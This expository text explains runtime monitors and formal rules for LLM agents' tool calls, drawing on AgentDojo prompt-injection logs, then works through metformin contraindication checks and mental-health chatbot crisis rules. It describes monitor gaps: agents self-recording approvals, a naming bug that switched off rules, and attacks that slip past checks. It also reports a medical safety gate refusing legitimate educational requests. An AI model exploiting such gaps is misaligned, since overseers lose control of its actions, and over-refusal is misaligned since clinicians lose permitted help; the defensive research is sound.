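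A call also has no effect until the tool runs, so software can hold the call while the monitor checks it. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor called ContrAgent that added about 0.16 milliseconds per call in one test. When ContrAgent rejects a call, it removes the call from its history, so a refund that never happened does not count towards a limit. It then sends the agent a message, which can name a step that has to come first.

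Some rules about tool calls remain hard to check. An email tool's recipient is a typed field, but the body is prose, and deciding whether it promises a refund takes the same fact extraction as any other reply. Rules about history need a reliable record of earlier events. Rules about purpose are harder still, because nothing in a call shows why the agent made it. Mondl and colleagues translated into Cedar a medical policy that allows access to patient data only for patient care. Their rule blocks a call if its "purpose" field contains anything except the phrase "patient care". The agent fills in that field, so the rule checks only the stated purpose. The rule also does not apply to calls without that field.

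### Five general rules on recorded runs

A company with many agents would like a few rules that fit all of them, such as "get approval before any payment". *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports a test of five such rules, all of the same form:

always, for every action a: risky(a) → once approved(a)

The five kinds of risky action are deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. The team replayed logs from AgentDojo instead of running agents. AgentDojo is a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows hostile instructions hidden in the emails and other data it reads. The logs came from GPT-4o without any defences and included 1,931 successful attacks and 123 benign runs.

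| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results because none of the runs contains an approval. "Once approved" is therefore false at every step, and the rules flag every risky action. A list of forbidden words would have produced the same verdicts. In banking, at least one rule flagged an action in 19 of the 24 benign runs, because legitimate banking tasks often involve payments or other actions that the rules treat as risky.

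Whether those 19 are false alarms depends on what counts as approval. A user who writes "pay this invoice" has arguably approved the payment, but the log contains no approval event for the monitor to read. AgentDojo also gives the agent only one user message, at the start of each run, so the user cannot approve anything later.

In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. The team presents this as early warning, but rules that flag every payment and every message may well have fired on an earlier, legitimate step.

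General rules also need a way to recognise risky actions, because tool names differ between agents. The team matched keywords in the names, and the results agreed with hand-made labels for 47 of 54 tools. An early version treated any name containing "ack" as an acknowledgement, and therefore as an approval. This included "invite_user_to_slack" and one other Slack tool. The two tools were called 595 times, and each call switched off the rules for the rest of its run. After the team fixed the mistake, detection on the Slack tasks rose from 40% to 64%.

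The same rules flagged 347 of 483 recorded attacks (72%) in STAC, a benchmark of harmful sequences whose individual steps look harmless. Four monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347. Their agreement is good evidence that they evaluated the formula correctly, but it doesn't show that the formula was good. On R-Judge, whose unsafe records mostly concern leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice, the rules flagged 24% of the unsafe records and 16% of the safe ones.

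### Rules about a particular payee

Replacing "any payment" with a condition on the payee makes better use of the log. Consider two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the first, the user owes money to a supplier, and the supplier's account number appears among the past transactions. In the second, a hostile email asks for a payment to an account that appears nowhere else. The final calls look alike, and only the earlier lookup distinguishes them. The refined rule is:

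always, for every payee p: transfer(p) → once known(p)

A payee is "known" if the account data has already listed it as a sender or recipient. The team wrote a similar rule for email recipients, based on contacts in the user's directory and calendar.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| Payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24%) |
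| Any email or other export | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15%) |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (11%) |

The refined payee rule removed almost half of the unwanted alarms and lost about an eighth of the detections. These benign samples are tiny, but logs from AgentDojo's other models show the same pattern, with 75 fewer alarms in 700 benign banking runs. Because the refinement can only remove alarms, only the size of the drop is informative. Refining the email rule helped less. With both refinements and the remaining general rules in place, the share of benign runs flagged across all four areas fell only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because other rules still flagged many of the same runs.

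A first payment to a new plumber would still raise an alarm under the payee rule. The bank could ask the customer to confirm new payees, as long as the confirmation is logged. Any rule of this kind can be no more reliable than the log it is checked against.

### What a log has to record

The replay study proposes twelve fields for every event. The examples below apply them to the shop.

| Field | Entry for an $80 refund | A rule that needs it |
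|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 3 March, 14:02:10 | An approval lapses after 24 hours |
| actor | Support agent | Only a manager may approve |
| tool | Payment system | The agent pays through no other tool |
| action | Refund | Refunds above $50 need approval |
| object | Order 1182 | Each order gets at most one refund |
| recipient | Card ending 4471 | Refunds go to the original card |
| source | Order database | The card number comes from the shop's records |
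| approval_id | Approval 57 | Each approval covers one refund |
| session_id | Chat 9036 | The customer authenticated in this chat |
| state_before | Paid and delivered | Only delivered orders qualify |
| state_after | Refunded | The order's status matches the payment |
| trust_domain | The shop's own systems | Outside text cannot supply an approval |

Software can easily record most of the data needed for these checks when it makes a tool call. However, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge contain no real timestamps and no structured record of the system's state before and after each action, so timed rules were tested on logs written for the purpose. Under a 24-hour limit, the monitor allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after it. This shows that the logic works as intended, but not how often real agents would break such a rule.

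An approval field also stays empty if the agent never asks for approval. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents whose policy requires confirmation, users write about seven messages per run. The team searched 1,980 recorded runs and found explicit permission before a change to the records in 52.5% of them, compared with 0.6% of STAC's runs before the harmful step. But users gave this permission in prose, and none of τ-bench's 26 tools records an approval. A shop with logs like these would still have to extract approvals from the text or add a button that creates an approval event directly.

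### A medical policy in Cedar

Hong and colleagues had coded 23 rules of their 88-rule medical policy by hand. Mondl and colleagues used software to translate more of it, in four steps:

1. A program generates a Cedar schema from the definitions of the agent's tools.
2. Gemini 3 Pro reads the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy, and writes candidate rules.
3. Cedar's own tools look for syntax errors, names missing from the schema, contradictions, and rules that can never apply. The model gets up to three retries.
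4. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the rules match the original text, and its comments go back to the first model.

The result leaves out four whole sections of the policy, on matters such as clinical reasoning and how the agent presents itself, because they depend on what the agent writes. Cedar keeps no history, so a separate program supplies facts about the conversation. One such fact, "pending_write_confirmed", is true when the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed it.

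The team then replayed recorded runs through the rules. A "write" here is an attempt to add something to a patient's record, such as a test result or a prescription.

| Recorded runs on the original tasks | Runs | Runs that attempted a write | Of these, blocked by Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain web requests | 300 | 89 | 89 (100%) |
| Typed tools | 300 | 84 | 79 (94%) |
| Typed tools with Hong's checks | 300 | 86 | 85 (99%) |

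On tasks designed to provoke violations, the rules blocked all 99 runs that attempted a write. These results show that the translated rules apply to far more situations than the 23 hand-coded rules, but not that they are correct, because a single rule forbidding every write would also score 100% throughout. The original tasks are ordinary clinical work, and many require a write. Mondl and colleagues measured coverage but did not test whether an agent could still finish its tasks.

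In Hong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 completed 67% of the tasks with the team's checks switched on. Cedar blocked 167 of the 300 runs recorded with those checks, including 82 that only read data, and let 133 through. If the 67% describes the same 300 runs, about 201 of them succeeded, so Cedar would have stopped at least 68 successful runs. Some of these may have broken a rule that Hong's team had not coded. The two rules that fired most, 416 times each, both require the user's confirmation before a write.

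At least one other rule looks wrong for general use. To match Hong's checks, Mondl's team had Claude Opus 4.7 copy extra rules from the code of Hong's tools. One of these, which fired 280 times, requires every order that states a priority to be marked "stat", meaning immediate. A rule from the written policy forbids that marking unless the user has asked for urgency. If a doctor orders a routine blood test, the agent can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority out. A contradiction check would not detect this problem, because it is still possible to satisfy both rules.

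*AutoCedar* tests whether translations into Cedar are correct. The system splits a policy into small conditions, one for each requirement, and a person or a language model approves each condition separately. Software then calculates a floor, the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, the set it may allow. A language model writes the Cedar policy, and a solver looks for requests that it wrongly allows or denies. In one example, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from the policy, the solver found a request that let the producer download an embargoed track.

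The researchers tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements, each with a reference policy that they had compiled separately. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89%), compared with 132 (66%) when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed every check against their approved floor and ceiling, but the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 16 of the 19, only the floor was wrong. It included requests that the reference denies, so the solver forced the policy to be too permissive.

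The schema can also be wrong before anyone writes a rule. If it gives each user only a role, such as "band member", then a member of one band can download another band's album. AutoCedar's model instead linked each album to its band and each band to its members. No later check could have caught the error in the role-only schema, because every check uses the schema's vocabulary.

### Enforcing order while the model writes

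Agent-C, which checks each proposed call with a solver, has the memory that Cedar lacks. Kamath and colleagues tested it on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, 115 in retail and 50 in air travel. They wrote the policy for each domain by hand in Agent-C's language. In the table, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Tasks | Policy followed, no checks | Completed, no checks | Completed, with Agent-C |
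|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93% | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70% | 42% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 92% | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 38% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35% | 17% | 36% |

With Agent-C, every model followed the policy in 100% of runs. This is expected, because Kamath and colleagues prove that the system releases a call only if the trace still complies with the formal rules. The completion scores are more informative. They rose a great deal for small open models, but Claude's airline score rose by less than two points, even though 30% of its runs without Agent-C had broken the policy. In most of those cases, blocking the violation did not lead the agent to a correct solution.

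The team also wrote 17 attacks for each domain, in which a customer tries to obtain something forbidden, and listed by hand the actions that would count as harm. Unguarded Claude caused harm in 29% of the retail attacks, and no agent with Agent-C caused any. The set of attacks is small, and the same people wrote both the attacks and the rules.

Some rules require the user's explicit agreement. For these, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, "action_confirmed", which only records an approval in the trace. Since the agent calls this tool itself, the record may show only that the agent reported an approval. The 100% figure covers the order of the calls, not whether the user actually agreed.

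With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average with enforcement and 333 seconds without it. The extra time may come from the solver, but also from rejected calls, since the model has to write another call after each rejection.

To find out whether users could avoid writing the rules by hand, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce them from the English retail policy. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same 100% conformance and 42% task completion as the handwritten ones. They included some superfluous checks, which evidently did no harm. Without any checks, this small model broke the policy in 77% of the retail tasks, so there were many violations to prevent. But the test used one policy, one agent and only ordinary customers. A missing restriction might go unnoticed until someone tried to exploit it, and the team did not run the hostile tasks with the machine-written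 rules.

### Triggers and contracts

AgentSpec uses simpler rules. As Xiao and colleagues describe it, each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions on the current situation, and an action to take if they hold. Kamath and colleagues wrote the τ-bench policies as AgentSpec rules for comparison. With these rules, agents using three Qwen3 models followed the policy in 65% to 86% of ordinary runs, up from 23% to 38% without checks. AgentSpec's developers might have written better rules, but even with these rules, Qwen3-32B completed slightly more airline tasks with AgentSpec (39%) than with Agent-C (36%).

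ContrAgent uses contracts, which separate what the agent may assume from what it must guarantee. For refunds, the assumption might be that the shop's policy service supplies a valid limit, and the guarantee might be that the agent never refunds more than that limit. If the service returns no valid limit, ContrAgent reports a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent. A language model drafts the contracts from a fixed vocabulary of checkable facts, and people review them.

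Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and tested the system on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, including banking, healthcare and hotels. The written procedure permits some of the benchmark's tasks and forbids others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
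| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured tree of conditions, which the team compiled into contracts, so the experiment provides little evidence about translating ordinary prose into contracts.

The team also replayed AgentDojo's attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked under 1% of legitimate work, far less than the five general rules flagged. But each task's legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference answers, which a real bank would not have. Of the attacks ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others succeeded through the text of its reply.

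Finally, Xiao and colleagues replayed the SOPBench contracts on 5,435 unsafe runs recorded from 23 models. The contracts caught 75% of them. Supplying the correct value for the most influential fact raised the share only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to conditions the contracts did not cover.

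## Worked case: drug contraindications

When a hospital's AI assistant tells a patient to take a drug, the recommendation is in prose, but the facts that could make it dangerous are mostly in the patient's record. Metformin, a common tablet for type 2 diabetes, is a good test of whether a check can compare the two, because its main restriction is a single number for kidney function. The kidneys remove metformin from the body. If they work poorly, the drug can build up and cause lactic acidosis, a potentially deadly excess of lactic acid in the blood.

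### From the label to formulas

Doctors usually judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Its unit is millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface (mL/min/1.73 m²), which makes people of different sizes comparable. The American drug regulator, the FDA (2016), required manufacturers to put these instructions on all metformin labels:

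- Measure eGFR before treatment starts and at least once a year afterwards.
- Metformin is contraindicated (the patient must not take it) if eGFR is below 30.
- Starting metformin is not recommended if eGFR is between 30 and 45.
- If eGFR falls below 45 in a patient who already takes metformin, assess the benefits and risks of continuing. If it falls below 30, stop.

The ban below 30 translates directly:

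for every medicine m: (recommends(m) and contains(m, metformin)) → eGFR ≥ 30

Here "recommends(m)" is true if the reply tells the patient to start or keep taking m. The advice for values between 30 and 45 is harder to translate, because "not recommended" is weaker than a ban and someone has to decide what software should do about it. Suppose the hospital wants a clinician to approve every new prescription in that range, and wants a recorded assessment before anyone continues. It then needs two more formulas:

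(starts(m) and contains(m, metformin)) → (eGFR ≥ 45 or clinician_approved)

(continues(m) and contains(m, metformin)) → (eGFR ≥ 45 or risks_assessed)

All three formulas apply together, so a clinician's approval can't let a patient with an eGFR of 28 start metformin. The hospital also has to decide how to treat values at the boundaries. The label is unclear about whether the range for starting includes 45 itself, and these formulas assume that it doesn't. If the laboratory rounds its results, a true value of 29.6 is reported as 30 and passes.

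Another instruction depends on the order of events. Some patients, including those with an eGFR between 30 and 60, must stop metformin before or at the time of a scan that uses iodine-based contrast dye. They may restart if a test 48 hours later shows stable kidney function. For these patients, the rule has the same form as the shop's rule about withdrawn consent:

always (recommends metformin → not ((not stable_result) since contrast_scan))

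The software that supplies "stable_result" has to ignore any test made too soon after the scan.

### Nine replies

Suppose the hospital treats any eGFR result older than 12 months as missing. The check would then handle nine situations as follows.

| eGFR and reply | Verdict | Mechanical part | Part that needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28: "Take metformin with dinner" | Broken | Comparing 28 with 30 | Recognising a recommendation |
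| 34: "Start metformin tonight" | Broken unless a clinician has approved | Comparing 34 with 30 and 45, finding the approval | The clinician's decision |
| 34: "Keep taking your metformin" | Broken unless someone has assessed the risks | The same comparisons, finding the assessment | Weighing benefit against risk |
| No result: "Take metformin with dinner" | Undetermined | Noticing that the value is missing | Recognising a recommendation |
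| 52, three years ago: the same reply | Undetermined | Comparing dates | Choosing the 12-month limit, once and in advance |
| 28: "Take your Glucophage" | Broken | Looking up the brand | Recognising a recommendation |
| 28: "Take Janumet twice a day" | Broken | Looking up both ingredients | Recognising a recommendation |
| 28: "Take your usual diabetes pill" | Depends on the record | Listing the patient's diabetes tablets | Working out which tablet the reply means |
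| 28: "Don't take metformin" | Satisfied | Evaluating the formula | Recognising the negation |

The patient's medication list may show which drug "your usual diabetes pill" refers to. If every diabetes tablet on the list contains metformin, the reply breaks the rule whichever tablet is meant. If the list contains metformin and another diabetes drug, the reply breaks the rule under one reading but not the other, so the result of the check remains undetermined.

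A warning can also contain a recommendation. "Metformin isn't ideal for your kidneys, but keep taking it until you see the doctor" tells a patient with an eGFR of 28 to continue a contraindicated drug. An extractor that looks for a warning would let it through. If the patient has no eGFR on file, "You can start metformin if your blood test is fine" is harder to classify, because it recommends the drug only on the condition that the check is meant to enforce. The hospital's definition of "recommends" should specify whether conditional advice counts.

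Both undetermined cases should block the reply, since a wrong approval could do serious harm. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach in a model that judges medical AI responses. The model uses only two labels, and "unsafe" covers both known violations and cases where missing or conflicting information leaves a serious concern unresolved. This fails closed, but a hospital would do better to label the two separately, because a patient with an eGFR of 28 needs a different drug, while a patient with no result needs a blood test.

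The hospital can test the finished check with pairs of cases that differ only in the deciding fact, such as an eGFR of 30 versus 29. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark built on this principle. Its developers turned published drug-safety recommendations into structured rules, checked the rules by hand against their sources, and wrote questions that vary the patient information that determines whether a rule applies.

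### Drug names and patient records

The FDA's 2016 notice lists 21 brands that contain metformin, 16 of them combined with a second drug. None of the brand names includes "metformin", and some, such as Kazano and Synjardy, give no hint of it. A program needs a drug dictionary to recognise them, just as it needs one to link Advil to ibuprofen, and someone has to add new products as they appear. *MedRule-KG* (2025) describes a checker that looks up every drug name in this way before it applies fixed rules.

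Relying on a language model's memory for a drug's ingredients is riskier than looking them up in a dictionary. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on real patient records from Britain's public health service. Three of the records included Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. A lookup would have prevented the model's error in each: it treated the drug as containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, as a calcium channel blocker in another and as an opioid in the third.

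Prescription records can also be wrong about what a patient is taking. One woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription on file, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been receiving it, probably from a hospital clinic whose prescriptions did not appear in her family doctor's records. A 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two similar blood-pressure drugs, but according to a note, one was a temporary substitute while the other was out of stock. The fact "continues(m)" is therefore uncertain if it comes only from these records. The assistant could ask the patient, although patients may not know what their tablets contain.

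The measurement a label uses can also change. Metformin labels used the level of creatinine in the blood until 2016, when the FDA replaced it with eGFR because eGFR also accounts for factors such as age and sex. A program written for the old label would have kept returning verdicts after the change, with no error message to show that its rule was out of date.

### Six kinds of drug rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What software can look up | What may need judgement |
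|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraindication | Metformin with an eGFR below 30 | Ingredients and the latest result | Very little |
| Relative contraindication | Starting metformin with an eGFR of 34 | The same facts | Whether the benefit outweighs the risk |
| Interaction | Warfarin with aspirin | Every pair of drugs the patient takes | Whether the pair matters for this patient |
| Dose limit | At most 2,550 mg of metformin a day | The total from all products | Whether the patient takes them all |
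| Allergy class | A cephalosporin after an allergic reaction to penicillin | The classes of both drugs | How serious the earlier reaction was |
| Pregnancy | The acne drug isotretinoin in pregnancy | The latest pregnancy record | Whether it is still current |

Checking for absolute contraindications comes closest to a table lookup, provided the patient's record contains the condition. Salix's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Glumetza, a brand of metformin, lists three: an eGFR below 30, known hypersensitivity to metformin, and metabolic acidosis, in which the blood is too acidic. The first two can be stored in the record as values, but a patient may develop acidosis before anyone records it.

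The wording of a label shows which restrictions leave room for judgement. A metformin label reproduced by NDCList, a website that copies official drug labels, describes the drug as "contraindicated" in severe kidney disease but "not recommended" in liver disease. Turning both into bans would stop doctors from prescribing metformin to patients with mild liver disease who might benefit. A lookup can identify these patients but can't determine whether their need for the drug outweighs the danger.

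A rule for dose limits has to apply to the total amount of a drug across products, as with the shop's two $49 refunds. According to NDCList's *FDA Label for Metformin*, the daily maximum is 2,550 mg for ordinary tablets and 2,000 mg for one extended-release version. If a patient takes 1,000 mg of ordinary metformin and a combination tablet with 500 mg of metformin, each twice a day, both prescriptions are below the 2,550 mg limit, but the total is 3,000 mg.

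Normand and colleagues found that their language model handled such rules poorly. One patient took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet. The model flagged a duplicate and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although the doctor intended a dose of 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. In another case, the model recommended reducing a 68-year-old man's dose of the blood thinner apixaban because of his creatinine level, but the guideline also requires the patient to be over 80 or to weigh less than 60 kg. A formula joining the creatinine condition to the age-or-weight condition with "and" would have required both every time.

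The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of drugs, and a patient on 15 drugs has 105 pairs to check. A table that lists every known interaction will flag many that don't matter. The same model generated a warning about muscle damage from low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine, but this interaction is significant only with a high dose of atorvastatin or with the related drug simvastatin, so the table needs to include doses as well as drug names.

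A record of pregnancy goes out of date. A 32-year-old woman on the combined contraceptive pill had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, and the model recommended that she stop the pill immediately. She might no longer have been pregnant, so the model should have asked. A program that treated a patient as pregnant until someone entered "not pregnant" would have made the same mistake.

Patients with several illnesses fall under several guidelines, whose recommendations can conflict. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that translates recommendations into logic and uses the solver Z3 to find conflicts. The system scored 0.86 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, although its automatic extraction step had an error rate of 20%. GPT-5, working from retrieved text, scored 0.30. The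 language models in the comparison tended to label conflicting recommendations as merely related or neutral. After a conflict is correctly identified, a clinician still has to decide which recommendation should prevail.

### Arden Syntax and local data

Hospitals were writing rules like these for computers long before language models. Arden Syntax, which became a standard in 1992, was meant to let them share the rules. Each rule is a small module that specifies which event triggers it, which data it reads, what condition it tests and what it then does. The metformin condition would be easy to share, because "eGFR is below 30" means the same everywhere. But every hospital stores its laboratory results differently, so the module also needs a local database query, which Arden Syntax places between curly braces:

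```
egfr := read last {local query for eGFR results};
```

A hospital that receives the module has to rewrite whatever is inside the braces, and an error there passes the wrong value to a correct condition. This became known as the "curly braces problem". It has been reduced by shared vocabularies such as SNOMED CT, which gives each clinical term a code that many hospitals use. But one idea in a rule can still correspond to many codes.

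Normand and colleagues ran into this problem when they translated ten prescribing rules from English into database queries for the records of 2.1 million adults in north-west England. For "non-selective NSAIDs", which are anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, they had to find dozens of product codes. The coding assistant Claude Code wrote the queries with access to the SNOMED CT database, and the team checked whether the patients each query found made clinical sense. They dropped two of the ten rules because of errors in the queries. The rules were established safety indicators for British family doctors, so even well-tested rules written in English can go wrong when someone connects them to local data.

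### When clinicians disagree with an alert

A clinician then reviewed 73 patients whom the other eight rules had flagged, and agreed in 51 cases (70%) that the problem needed action. The share varied with the kind of rule. These are six of the eight:

| Rule | Clinician agreed |
|---|---|
| Diltiazem or verapamil (heart drugs) in heart failure | 6 of 6 |
| NSAID with a peptic ulcer | 9 of 9 |
| Warfarin with an antibiotic | 7 of 10 |
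| Beta-blocker with asthma | 6 of 10 |
| Antipsychotic in dementia | 5 of 9 |
| Methotrexate without a liver test | 5 of 10 |

The numbers are small, but they fit the distinction between absolute and relative restrictions. The clinician agreed with every alert from the first two rules, which Normand and colleagues class as absolute contraindications, but with only about half the alerts from the last two. In the disputed cases, 20 of the 22 patients had some other problem, so rules that flag the wrong concern can still find patients who need attention. The review doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions the rules missed, because the team designed the queries to find clear cases rather than every case.

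In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many overrides may have been justified, for instance because the clinician already knew about the risk and was monitoring the patient. But clinicians who often dismiss alerts may also dismiss important ones.

A patient can't override a monitor that blocks the assistant's reply, so the hospital has to be more selective about what it blocks. It makes sense to block automatically only for absolute contraindications or missing evidence about them, and to send relative contraindications to a clinician with the relevant values attached.

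### How language models handle the same rules

Some developers let a language model judge each prescription instead of using the table. In *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well models choose drugs when a patient has a contraindication or takes an interacting drug. They collected 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 interactions from medical websites, and had language models write consultations around them. In each of 2,443 cases, the model under test had to choose between three drugs: one unrelated to the symptoms, one that would treat them but was unsafe for this patient, and one that was effective and safe.

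The best model, DeepSeek-R1, chose correctly in 59% of the contraindication cases and 38% of the interaction cases. The eight models, all now old, averaged 28% on interactions. That is worse than guessing, probably because the unsafe drug looks like the obvious treatment. Zhao and colleagues counted a drug as safe if their database did not list the particular risk in the scenario, so the answer key could be wrong if the drug was unsafe for another reason or the database was incomplete.

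Once software had extracted the patient's conditions and medicines from the conversation, it could have looked up every expected answer in the database that Zhao and colleagues used to write the questions. These scores therefore don't mean that the rules are hard for a program to apply.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests models trained specifically to check prescriptions. It contains 5,001 invented scenarios covering 87 drugs, including metformin. Each has a patient profile with 20 fields, a proposed prescription and a verdict of safe or unsafe, with labels for 17 kinds of risk. Claude wrote the scenarios from published drug references, and five medical students reviewed about a tenth of them. About half the safe cases contain something that looks dangerous but isn't, so a model can't succeed by flagging every patient who has an illness.

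Without special training, the models made little use of the patient's profile. When Khosravi and colleagues left it blank, the small model Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell only from 82% to 81%, although the question still mentioned some facts about the patient. The team then trained models to write out the evidence for each kind of risk before deciding whether it applied. The best one, Qwen3-14B, reached 94.5% accuracy on 11 drugs that were not in its training data. It caught 96% of the unsafe prescriptions and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones.

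Performance also varied by kind of risk. The trained Qwen3-14B had an F1 of 0.98 for pregnancy, 0.84 for interactions and 0.81 for kidney disease, but only 0.62 for dosage and 0.51 for allergies. The low score for dosage is a good reason to use a program for the arithmetic.

The results were much worse on real patients' records. Khosravi and colleagues took these from a national health survey, hospital admissions and reports of side effects, and used fixed rules to label each prescription safe or unsafe.

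| Source of cases | Safe prescriptions Qwen3-14B flagged before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | 15% | 7% |
| Side-effect reports | 67% | 96% |
| Health survey | 58% | 91% |
| Hospital admissions | 58% | 98% |

Training reduced false alarms on the invented patients but made the model flag nearly every real one. Khosravi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate detail with danger because the invented profiles were simpler. They also warn that their labels are imperfect, which may exaggerate the false alarm rates. Even so, the 94.5% figure alone would have badly misled a hospital.

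The profiles also complicate the metformin rule because they give kidney function as creatinine clearance in mL/min, which is related to the label's measure but isn't adjusted for body size. A program that compared this number directly with 30 would apply the label's threshold to the wrong quantity.

Normand and colleagues had a clinician review the model's full assessments for 277 real patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. But only 130 assessments (47%) were fully correct, meaning that the model either identified every problem and proposed a suitable remedy, or correctly found no problem. The clinician saw the model's answers before judging, which probably made the results look better.

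Of the 178 recorded failures, only 25 were factual errors, such as the mistakes about Monomil XL. Most came from applying correct knowledge badly, which a better drug table would not prevent. In 51 cases the model was overconfident when it should have looked for more information, and in 49 it applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient. For example, it proposed restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman whose treatment had probably stopped as part of her end-of-life care.

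The model was also inconsistent. When the team repeated the assessments, the model gave the same result for only 63% of the patients it had not flagged the first time. A formula always returns the same verdict for the same facts, but the verdict can still vary if a language model supplies those facts.

The one failure that the clinician classed as potentially severe shows a limit of contraindication rules. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which is contraindicated in that condition. The model identified the contraindication and recommended stopping the drug immediately, but she needed it, or a safer substitute, to control her heart rate. A monitor that checked only whether a reply recommended a contraindicated drug would have approved this advice. The hospital would need separate rules about stopping treatment, such as one requiring a clinician's approval before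 the assistant tells anyone to stop a heart drug.

### Limiting the check to prescriptions

A contraindication check can also do harm by applying to the wrong replies. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system of cooperating language-model agents that answers clinicians' questions. Its safety gate checks each draft against a short table of dangerous combinations, such as anti-inflammatory painkillers with intestinal bleeding, or ACE inhibitors (a class of blood-pressure drugs) with pregnancy. If a draft matches the table, the system either refuses or adds a warning. In one example, a clinician asks for a translation of a leaflet that recommends loperamide for diarrhoea in a patient with a fever. Loperamide is contraindicated in that case, so the system can add a warning in the leaflet's language.

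Cruz and Rey-Blanco first applied the gate to every kind of task. On a sample of 50 cases from HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of clinicians' conversations, the score fell by 13.8 percentage points because the system began refusing educational requests and requests for help countering misinformation when they mentioned drugs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco then limited the gate to text that prescribes something, such as a translated prescription or discharge instructions. They estimate that the limited gate raised the score by 2.2 points on the full set of 525 cases.

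Both figures are uncertain, with a sampling error of about 7 points for 50 cases and 2.3 points for 525, so the gain could be due to chance. The benchmark also scores the whole answer, so neither figure measures how many dangerous recommendations the gate stopped. The reported refusals are more persuasive because they show the system treating a mention of a drug as a recommendation to take it.

The metformin formula avoids that confusion in principle, since it applies only when "recommends(m)" is true. But if "recommends" is defined narrowly, the formula can miss harmful replies. A patient with an eGFR of 28 might ask how people usually take metformin, receive a general answer with doses and times, and follow it. The reply satisfies the formula because it doesn't recommend metformin to this patient in particular. The hospital could add a second rule that requires a warning in general answers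 about a drug the patient must not take. A program can look up the warning in the same table and append it to the reply.

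## Worked case: crisis rules for mental-health chatbots

The metformin rule depends on a laboratory measurement, but no laboratory test can show whether someone who writes "I can't take it anymore" to a chatbot is in danger. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on about 2,000 mental-health messages in *Between Help and Harm* and found that all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) used messages and replies from that dataset in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* to test a safety layer that checks each reply against four rules. For this one set of rules, they measured most stages of the work, from the clinicians' disagreements to the drawbacks of failing closed.

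### Four rules

Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, both members of the research team, settled the rules. Their colleagues had drafted them from published guidelines, and the trainees corrected and finalised them:

- **Crisis resources.** If the message indicates a crisis, or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain 988 (the American suicide and crisis line) or 911.
- **Referral.** If the user's condition is at least moderately severe, the reply must suggest contacting a licensed medical or mental-health professional.
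- **Medication.** The reply must not name a medicine and give a dose or instructions for taking it.
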